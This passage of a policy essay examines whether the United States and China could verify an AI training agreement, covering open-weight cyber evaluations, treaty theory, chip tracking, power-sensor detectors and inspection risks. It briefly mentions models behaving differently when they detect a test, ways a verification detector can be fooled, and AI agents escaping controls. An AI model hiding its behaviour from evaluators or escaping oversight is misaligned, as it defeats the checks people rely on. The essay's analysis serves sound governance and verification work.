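The gap in capability varies by skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as one released four months earlier. An overall lead of eight months could therefore be much shorter in the skill that a particular limit covers.

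In July, British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers had it carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack in one of 10 attempts. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

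These results show that a holdout can already release a model able to attack a small, poorly defended network when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They don't show that such a model could break into a well-defended network, since the simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. Still, the time between an American company first seeing a capability and its public release elsewhere may be getting shorter. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute warned defenders have "a short window to prepare".

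Chinese institutions have found problems in these models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Beijing therefore doesn't have to rely on Washington for evidence that safeguards are a problem. But the releases, like the chip smuggling, provide little evidence about whether China would keep a rule it had accepted.

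### The case for starting small

The coverage argument favours bringing in every capable state from the start. But a reluctant state can bargain the rules down before it joins. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states comply with most treaties partly because many treaties require little change. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway.

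*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, models what happens when a group grows in stages. If everyone negotiates at once, the least willing states pull the rules towards what they prefer. If a few keen states begin alone, they can agree on more demanding rules and admit others as they become willing to accept them. The final group may be almost as broad as if everyone had joined at the start, with more demanding rules. For AI, this might mean that a few governments first require outside testing and secure storage of model parameters, and admit China when it is ready to do the same.

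Starting with a small group and expanding it later works only if outsiders can't undo the early members' gains in the meantime. Gains from testing methods and security standards are mostly safe. A British laboratory that protects its models better is harder to steal from, whether or not China adopts the same standard. A halt on new capabilities is more vulnerable because a country outside it keeps advancing, so the founders have to persuade China to join before they lose their lead.

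The strategy also needs like-minded founders, and the United States has rejected global rules. A small group of keen states could agree on strict rules without the United States, but those rules would bind few of the frontier AI companies. The SI Dialogue requires little of either member, as the theory would predict, but China's reluctance isn't the only reason.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett explains why even states that want an agreement may stay out of it. He studies treaties that no outside power can enforce, which last only if each member prefers staying to leaving. Suppose, in a simplified version, that each state that restrains itself loses 5 points and gives every state, including itself, 2 points. Three states can gain by restraining themselves together, because each receives 6 and loses 5. If one left, the other two would lose more than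 they received and would stop, so all three have a reason to stay. In a group of four, each gains 3 overall, but a state that left would still receive 6 from the others without giving up anything. The group therefore shrinks back to three, even if ten states would all be better off cooperating.

Some of this applies to AI. No world government could force the United States or China to keep a promise, and each would prefer that only the other hold back. But the small number of capable states makes cooperation easier. If the benefit in the example were 3 instead of 2, two states would be enough to sustain an agreement, and each would know that leaving would end the other's restraint as well. A US-China agreement could work this way if both governments preferred joint restraint to a race and could tell when the other had left. The model's assumption that states are equal is less realistic, because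 the leader has more to lose from a freeze and a holdout might gain a lasting military advantage as well as benefit from the others' restraint.

*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, models a way to enlarge these groups. Club members agree to a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. In the model, only groups that do very little are stable without penalties, but small tariffs on outsiders make a large group with deep cuts stable, because staying out then costs more than joining.

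An AI club could withhold chips, cloud computing or market access from states outside it, but these penalties give a state a reason to join only if joining ends them. The United States already denies China its best chips, whatever China does about AI safety, so China loses nothing more by staying outside a safety agreement. To make the chip controls an incentive to join, Washington would have to promise to relax them once China accepted the rules, but the chips would make China more capable.

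Access to markets might work better. An opinion piece in Just Security proposes testing standards that any model, American or foreign, could pass. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a reason to improve its safeguards, even without a treaty. The piece argues that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing, but GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that this is too pessimistic about at least one part of the test. The NIST standards would not be binding by themselves, however, and keeping a model out of American offices would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

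### Two rivals as founders

Scher and colleagues also start with a small group, but they choose its members for their capability. Their draft agreement makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Most frontier development takes place in these two countries, and Scher and colleagues think their combined influence could bring in nearly every other state. They also want few parties to have a say over rule changes, so that the council can make them quickly.

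They estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore offers cooperative states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposes export controls and sanctions on those that refuse. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project. China, which has been subject to American controls for years, would help run the agreement and punish those outside it.

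The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training a model. DeepSeek-R1, which China already had in early 2025, took about four times that many, so nobody could train a new model on that scale. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any collection of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

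The draft also restricts research into better training methods. The paper cites a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the limit could achieve what now takes nine times as much computation. Eventually, dangerous training might fit on ordinary computers that nobody could reasonably monitor. Both governments would therefore have to restrict what some of their scientists study, which is much more intrusive than capping data centres.

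Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, cost industry and investors money, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. It would also give up the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could accept their reasoning about coverage and still reject the halt. Scher and colleagues also recognise that the political will for a halt doesn't exist, and suggest beginning with transparency and other confidence-building measures.

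Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He agrees with Scher and colleagues that the United States should not expect a lasting benefit from pausing alone, but they disagree about whether China could ever be part of a pause.

Bessent's claim could mean that China won't pause while the United States carries on. That is very likely true, and equally true of the United States if China carries on. Or it could mean that China would refuse even if the United States offered to stop at the same time and let China confirm it. Only this second claim would rule out the MIRI plan, and it remains untested because neither government has publicly proposed a joint pause. The distrust is mutual. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese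 think tank, told a conference that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. If officials in both capitals plan on the assumption that the other side will race, both sides will race.

Bessent himself sees a need for Chinese cooperation on some dangers. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad reported that he told Axios after Xi's visit to Washington that he worried models with 80 or 90 per cent of American capability could spread around the world without safeguards.

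A shared rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models would address his worry more directly than a pause would. Companies in both countries could keep training new models, and other governments would soon notice if someone published a forbidden one. Beijing would still lose something, since open models help Chinese companies win users abroad and Xi has made sharing them part of China's appeal to other countries.

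## Can compliance by an untrusted state be checked?

A limit on training is harder to check than a ban on publishing dangerous models, since a company can train a model in secret. If the United States and China agreed on such a limit, each would want evidence that the other was complying before giving up its own plans.

Verification gives each government evidence of the other's compliance, so neither has to trust the other. An American official would need to judge whether Chinese leaders had reason to expect inspectors to catch them if they cheated, not whether those leaders were sincere. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She thinks negotiators should make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that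 keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice. Harack and colleagues add that verification helps states that comply by giving them an official way to prove it.

### When cheating stops paying

Wagman's condition can be stated exactly. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, C what it loses if others catch it, and p the probability that they do. On average, the state gains (1 − p)G − pC by cheating and zero by complying. Cheating therefore has no advantage over complying when p is at least G/(G + C).

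With a gain (G) of 10 and a loss (C) of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 per cent, so inspectors could miss almost three violations out of four and still deter a state that reasons this way. If G rose to 100 and C stayed at 30, they would have to catch 77 per cent. The effect of G on the threshold helps explain why the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification, since they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects AI to decide which country is strongest would put G much higher.

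The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses its gain. This may not be true of AI, because the state could keep copies of a model it has already trained. If it keeps the whole gain, cheating brings G − pC on average and the threshold becomes G/C, or 33 per cent in the first example. If G is larger than C, no detection rate is high enough to deter cheating.

Detection also achieves little if nobody punishes the violation. When C is zero, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and if the cheater also keeps its gain, even certain detection won't deter it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists possible responses including sanctions, export controls and even attacks. The other parties could also stop complying. That is probably the most believable threat between the United States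 and China, because a government that discovers its rival training a forbidden model would want to resume its own training anyway.

Several weak checks can be enough if they are independent. Suppose three independent checks each catch 20 per cent of violations. A violation escapes all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent, so together they catch 48.8 per cent, well above the 25 per cent threshold that none of them reaches alone. But if the three checks always succeed or fail together, they catch only 20 per cent. This could happen if satellite analysts, customs investigators and inspectors all worked from the same list of suspicious sites, because they would all miss a data centre that wasn't on it.

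More checks help only if they cover the way a state would cheat. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to break a rule on large-scale computing. A state could lie about what its computers did, openly declare forbidden work and hope that nobody noticed, run undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a hidden one. A rational cheater will choose whichever is least likely to be noticed. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 10 per cent in hidden ones, their chance of catching such a cheater is close to 10 per cent.

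### How much inspection a state can tolerate

Inspectors can raise p by seeing more, but what they see may also help their own armed forces. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for both.

Their argument is roughly that two rivals would both save money by building fewer weapons, but neither will do so unless it can detect cheating. An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of inspection. But inspection also reveals things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as weak points in a base's defences, which a rival could exploit in a war. Each state therefore has a maximum level it can tolerate. If the minimum is below the maximum, the rivals can agree on a level in between. If it is above, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state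 endangers the other, and both keep arming although both would prefer not to.

Under the deterrence condition, the more a state could gain by cheating, the higher p has to be, and the higher the minimum its rival needs to see. The belief that AI will be decisive therefore makes an agreement both more valuable and harder to verify.

According to Harack and colleagues, the conflict between transparency and security is worst when the information is very sensitive and when inspectors can't avoid seeing much more than they need to. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The conflict is milder when foreign spies already know what an inspection would reveal.

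Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated, so agreement is hardest when both are true.

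AI seems to belong in this hardest group. The same chips can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that plans cyberattacks, and a visitor to the data centre could not tell which. Banks, hospitals and armies also use the same kinds of chips, so an inspector who could read everything on them would learn far more than whether a country was obeying a limit on training.

But governments can choose rules that are easier to check. To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors need to know how large a run was, not whether it was military. Governments can also keep AI work physically separate from other activities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests building data centres that do only AI work, which it rates as highly feasible within one to two years, and keeping them away from sensitive military sites. Neither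 step would help much with a rule on AI weapons, because inspectors would need to examine the military use itself.

### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without its rival's permission: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. Economists have compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth to check whether the official figures were too high. An analyst could similarly investigate a supposed warehouse that uses as much power as a small town, since it might be a data centre.

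These methods work best on large sites. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That may be good enough for a rule that covers only the largest training runs. But the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so an unmonitored site hundreds of times too small for satellites to find reliably could still violate it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous training came to need fewer chips, the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of verification to fail.

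Public data on the location and ownership of AI chips has large gaps. Epoch AI located the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. It was better at tracing ownership, matching 15.7 million chips to particular companies and another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they would have to do much better before a government could be confident that no large collection of chips was missing.

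Chip accounting would reduce the need to search for hidden chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre and investigate any that went missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is practical because so few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. If inspectors could account for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

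Compliance would be harder to check in China than elsewhere. China makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as help from TSMC and ASML. Owners of smuggled American chips also have a reason not to declare them. The United States might have to promise not to punish these owners, since an accurate inventory would probably be more useful to it than another smuggling case.

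### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have located the chips still need to know what the chips are computing. A visit can establish only how many chips a building contains and how they are connected, and cameras can show only whether anyone moves them between visits.

The usual proposal is for the owner to declare what the chips did and for the other government to test the declaration. For example, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of a training run and check whether they get the same results. But they would need the model, the data and the code, which the owner wants to protect.

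Harack and colleagues suggest solving this with a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model under the agreement. During training, equipment in the company's own data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if someone later alters the data. The company then sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, where a program checks that the data match the codes and that the training was allowed. Only the result leaves the building, so the United States could learn that a training run was below the limit without learning how to copy the model.

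The codes must cover everything the data centre did, or the company could leave out the forbidden part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record timestamped codes for all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the owner would later have to account for all of it. It is meant to expose false declarations and undeclared work. It doesn't determine whether the declared work was allowed, and it can't be used on a data centre that nobody has found.

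Some AI chips already have security features that could produce similar records. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for use between rivals. Researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times. China would also have to worry about hidden functions in Nvidia's chips, and the United States about those in Huawei's.

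Separate sensors avoid some of these problems because both governments can examine a simple device more thoroughly than an advanced chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one such sensor, a probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, then fitted a statistical model to the patterns produced by permitted work, which meant answering users' requests or standing idle. Anything that looked different would set off an alarm, so the detector did not need examples of forbidden training or of attempts to disguise it.

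The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

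Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies that trained detectors on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 per cent accuracy from a chip's electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using readings from nine types of chip. But when the detectors had not learned from examples of one kind of disguised training, they detected only 48–88 per cent of it in the first study and 43 per cent in the second. An additional test raised the first study's rate to at least 98 per cent.

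Kimpson's own method has a different weakness, which is that it depends on accurate recordings of permitted work, and someone has to make them on the inspected state's chips. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. With another incomplete set, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, which would have looked like perfect compliance. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training on the chip to see whether the detector responds, but they would need to be present, so a sensor can't fully replace them.

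Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He also did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and changed their behaviour in response. A trial in a working data centre, with a skilled team trying to defeat the sensors, would give much better evidence of whether a government could rely on them.

### Asking the people

A large AI project also involves many people who know what is happening. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would do so. With 20 people, the chance would be less than 10 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why interviews and whistleblower programmes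 become less useful if AI systems take over much of the work.

Interviews also need little new technology, so governments could start them long before they had suitable sensors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

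A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project to foreign inspectors would face very different risks, as would an American engineer with a security clearance. An agreement would have to make such reports legal, and employees would have to trust their government to honor that. The 287 people would also be far from independent, because fear of the same threat could silence all of them. Baker and colleagues recommend regular meetings between inspectors and employees, which would at least give them an ordinary reason to meet.

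### Time and cost

Many parts of a verification system exist, but nobody has assembled one that could enforce a limit on AI training between rival states.

| Method | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | Long use in arms control | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Chip accounting | Trade and company records | A shared registry and access to factories |
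| Data-centre inspection | Experience from nuclear inspection | Agreed access to AI sites |
| Tests of declared work | Designs and small trials | A jointly secured data centre |
| Power and network sensors | Laboratory prototypes for power | Tests and production at scale |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Programmes in other fields | Legal protection and regular access |

Harack and colleagues think separate verification devices could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years to spread, because companies would have to design and sell new chips first. They expect that serious work on a full system to regulate data centres would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before verification could start at scale.

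This is a problem for any government that hopes to build the system during an emergency. A full pause could use up the American lead before the checks were ready. Interviews and intelligence could help in the meantime, but relying on them alone would be a large risk.

The cost of verification depends heavily on the method. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors to existing chips should be much cheaper, though precise checks might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Research funding has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants for one family of verification devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware research announced in 2025. Few people have had the money to build and test these systems, so the lack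 of tested ones is weak evidence that they can't work.

### Is an agreement with China "impossible to verify"?

Some AI safety agreements with Beijing could be verified, although McGuire claims in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any such agreement would be "impossible to verify". Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a joint project, and a promise not to publish certain models would be even easier to verify. McGuire's view deserves attention because he led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, but he gives no technical argument for it.

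McGuire is right if he means that the United States could not verify a limit on training today. No government has the sensors, the neutral data centre or the access to Chinese sites that it would need. But "impossible" implies that this can't change, and the technical work suggests that it could, at least for training that requires thousands of chips. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on a few dozen chips, his claim would be much closer to the truth.

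McGuire's own strategy also depends on some verification. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until China is far enough behind to accept limits, and predicts that China would then comply because it "would fear detection and reprisal" by an America with superior AI. If detection were impossible, a wider lead would not create that fear. McGuire could reply that better American AI would improve intelligence work enough to make detection possible. Such AI might help analysts find hidden data centres, but it is less clear how it would show them what the chips inside were computing. They would probably still need Chinese cooperation to learn that.

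McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments. If so, negotiators should demand a higher p and larger penalties, but the record doesn't show whether inspectors could detect a violation.

### Do Chinese regulators need to be independent?

Some proposed treaties would rely on politically independent national regulators to license AI companies and report violations. China is unlikely to create such a regulator. Its existing regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party, and their enforcement often follows the Party's current priorities. They have considerable power over companies, but a foreign government couldn't assume they would use it against the Party's wishes.

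How much this matters depends on who is cheating. A Chinese company might deceive Beijing, perhaps with help from local officials who want it to grow. During China's 2013 to 2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect industry. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Against this kind of cheating, a regulator needs to be independent of companies and local governments, and close ties to the central leadership may even help.

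If the Chinese government itself decided to cheat, a regulator that answered to the Party could not be expected to expose it. The United States should not have to depend on that regulator, because foreign inspectors and jointly tested equipment are meant to provide separate evidence. China has the same reason to seek evidence from outside American institutions such as CAISI.

Chinese regulators would still help determine who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government should report violations by its companies, because it can usually detect them sooner than foreigners can. Other governments could treat a violation as the company's crime if Beijing reported it promptly. But if inspectors discovered one that Beijing should have noticed months earlier, they would have grounds to suspect that Beijing was involved.

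Nuclear inspection shows that China can admit foreign inspectors without having independent regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civilian nuclear facilities, working with state bodies that are part of the Party-led system. China offers a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, the inspectors are not there to prove that it has no weapons. The inspections provide useful experience with visits, equipment and records, but little evidence about whether Beijing would let inspectors look for a forbidden project at a site it had not offered.

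### A Chinese case for verification before trust

Some Chinese scholars also want verification to come before trust. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China and the United States can cooperate on AI safety without first rebuilding trust. Dong points out that Cold War rivals used satellites, seismic sensors and inspections because they did not trust each other.

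Dong proposes that independent testers evaluate a model's most dangerous abilities before its release, using tests that others can repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm these facts without seeing the model's parameters or data. Harack and colleagues recommend something similar, but Dong distrusts existing American standards and thinks they also protect American companies. Dong therefore wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to design the tests together.

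Dong recognises that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and that companies update models too often for a single certificate to mean much. Testing would therefore have to be continuous. A larger gap is that the proposal concentrates on models that companies release or submit for testing. A government worried about a secret training run would also need to know where China's chips were and how they were being used. Dong, who writes as a scholar and not for the Chinese government, doesn't say whether foreign inspectors should be allowed into China's data centres.

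Verification could start relatively safely with China's open-weight models. Inspectors could test whether a data centre was running a particular published model, using the sensors and records that a stricter agreement would need. This would expose few of the company's secrets about the model itself, because anyone can already download it.

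## What could an untrusted state gain by being let in?

China would learn few secrets from inspecting a data centre that runs a published model, but it would gain more from most other forms of inclusion. Chinese inspectors could see secret technology, and Chinese researchers could learn safety techniques that also make models more capable. China could also gain access to powerful American models, or receive chips and other technology as a reward for joining.

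An untrusted state's gains should count against inclusion only if the state would not have made them as soon without it. Suppose Chinese engineers would work out a training method by themselves in nine months, but a joint project lets them learn it in three. The project shortens the United States' lead on that method by six months. If American researchers were going to publish the method in the second month, the project would not shorten the lead at all. Inclusion can also look worse if American companies secure their models so well that hackers can no longer reach them, because an inspector's visit might then become the easiest way to gain access.

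### Secrets seen during inspection

The fear that inspectors will spy has some basis in history. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence agents had worked undercover in the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons, so Saddam Hussein was partly right to suspect them. If an American negotiator raised Chinese espionage, a Chinese negotiator could just as easily cite this case.

Inspectors in an AI data centre could gather details of the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A hostile government could use this information to plan a break-in or sabotage. The model itself would be even more valuable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But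 an inspector would have to connect that drive to the right machine, and guards can prevent this.

Ideas are harder to guard because an inspector can memorize them. For example, an engineer who explains to an inspector why a training run stopped twice might give away a technique for keeping large runs stable. Interviews with staff may therefore reveal more useful knowledge than a camera or a power sensor would.

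China can also get such knowledge without sending inspectors. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had used his ordinary access as an employee to copy confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems while setting up a company in China. A foreign inspector would have far fewer opportunities than an employee, because guards would escort the inspector and the inspector's government would already be under suspicion.

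Limits on equipment can also reduce what inspectors learn. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and that the observed country can inspect the plane beforehand or supply its own. The United States still left the treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia used the flights to photograph critical infrastructure. By then, commercial satellites could take pictures about as detailed as the treaty allowed, so Russia probably learned little from the flights that it couldn't have learned in other ways.

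That defence is weaker for AI, because commercial satellites can't show what a chip is computing. An inspector inside a data centre would learn things that outsiders can't buy. This is a good reason to prefer checks that release only a yes or a no, such as those planned for a neutral data centre.

### Safety research that also improves models

Some safety research makes models more useful as well as safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. This makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful advice, but also much better at following instructions. A country that shared such a technique to make its rival's models safer would also make them more useful.

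Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint research could make the most advanced models everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than it helps the leading state. It could expose national secrets, such as a power grid's weak points, which researchers study to estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks. A partner could also misuse the project itself, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

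A country that leads in AI and one that is behind will see some of these risks differently. Someone who mainly fears AI itself should worry more about a joint project that makes American and Chinese models equally more capable, because both countries would have more dangerous models even though the American lead would stay the same. Someone who mainly fears China should worry more about a project that teaches Chinese researchers something their American partners already know, because that would shrink the lead without making the most advanced models more dangerous.

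Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of research for these risks. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table summarizes their reasons.

| Area | Main danger | How partners could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Revealing hardware secrets; a hidden flaw that lets a rival fake compliance | Agreed sensors; open development with rewards for finding flaws |
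| Protocols | States bending the rules to their own advantage | Keeping to knowledge that all sides already have |
| Infrastructure | A partner using shared computers for harmful work or planting backdoors | Sharing only general testing software; safeguards on shared computers |
| Evaluations | Revealing how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model | Testing less sensitive traits, such as bias |

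An untrusted state gains little from work on verification, because verification usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, doesn't reveal how to build a better model. Protocols mostly record what the parties already know, such as how a company should report an accident, so the engineers don't need to exchange secrets. But governments can use protocols for political advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have pushed through telecommunications standards that favour them and then enforced these on foreign companies in China, though they consider this kind of abuse the exception.

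Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. A tester who shared a new trick like this could immediately make a rival's model more capable. Even a test without such tricks can help a rival, because a government trying to build a model that plans cyberattacks could use the scores to measure its progress.

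This ranking rests on the researchers' reasoning rather than on a study of leaks from actual projects, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later work. None of them lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ranking mainly reflects a Western view of the problem. It also concerns research on verification, which reveals less than verification itself. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, design a power sensor together without either group entering the other's data centres.

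RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, warning that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance it. The paper suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. This approach fits what Bucknall and colleagues recommend on protocols, but it would rule out joint work on verification. That would be a large loss, because each government would have to trust equipment that the other had designed alone.

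Keeping Chinese researchers out of safety projects would also hide less from them than it seems to. Developers published the basic method of learning from human feedback years ago, and step-by-step instructions are public too. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign authors. From a government project, Chinese researchers would mainly gain unpublished results and the practical know-how that papers leave out.

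### When the United States helped a rival make its weapons safer

American officials faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. The United States had developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. A Soviet weapon with such a lock would be less likely to go off without Moscow's permission, which would make Americans safer too. The United States therefore shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, its main enemy.

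In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether two governments share a safety technology depends on its complexity as well as their willingness to share it. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on his work, note that early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. More complex safety systems require experts to work together and pass on skills that are hard to write down. Building that relationship takes time, and the experts may reveal other secrets as they work.

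Later cases roughly fit this account. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely on nuclear security in the 1990s, after the Cold War. American and Chinese laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but reportedly withheld the locks for legal reasons. Pakistani officials also reportedly suspected that American devices might contain a hidden kill switch.

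The Pakistani suspicion shows that the state receiving help also takes risks. China has the same reason to be wary of an American safety tool it can't examine, just as it is wary of hidden functions in Nvidia's chips. An AI equivalent of the early locks would need to be simple enough for American experts to explain and for Chinese experts to build themselves. A checklist for shutting down an AI agent that has escaped its controls might qualify, but a full system for supervising such agents probably would not, because its designers would have to explain much about how their own agents work.

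Safety technology can also make a dangerous system easier to use. A general who trusts the locks on nuclear weapons may be willing to send them to more bases, and an army that could control an AI agent reliably would be more willing to deploy it. This is a real drawback of helping a rival with safety. But an army that wants AI badly enough may deploy it before anyone can control it, and the resulting accidents could harm other countries. The case for helping is therefore strongest when the rival is going to use the technology anyway.

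### Access to the most powerful models

An inclusive regime could let China use American models through an API without getting their parameters. But even this access can be dangerous if the model is good enough at finding ways into computer systems. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese company.

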